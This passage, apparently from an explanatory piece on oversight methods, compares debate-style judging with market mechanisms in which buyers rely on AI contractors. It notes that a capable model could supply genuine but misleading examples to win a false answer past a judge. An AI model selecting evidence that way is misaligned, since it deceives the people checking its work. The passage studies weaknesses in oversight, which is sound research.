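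The politician still has to confirm that the submitted cases are genuine, but doesn't have to decide which ones are more persuasive. An employer could check whether a judge had done this properly without knowing the answer to the original question. However, the method requires the right side to have more evidence the judge can verify, and a capable model might find many genuine but misleading examples for a false answer.

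The market still has an advantage when buyers already have decisions to make, such as whether to trust a product or a news story, because they don't need an employer to give them a reason to care. But these buyers would rely on AI contractors to inspect the information, and giving the buyer a larger stake does not improve the contractor's judgment. Hearing both sides of an argument might not improve it either, since Carro and colleagues found that this helps some model judges and not others.
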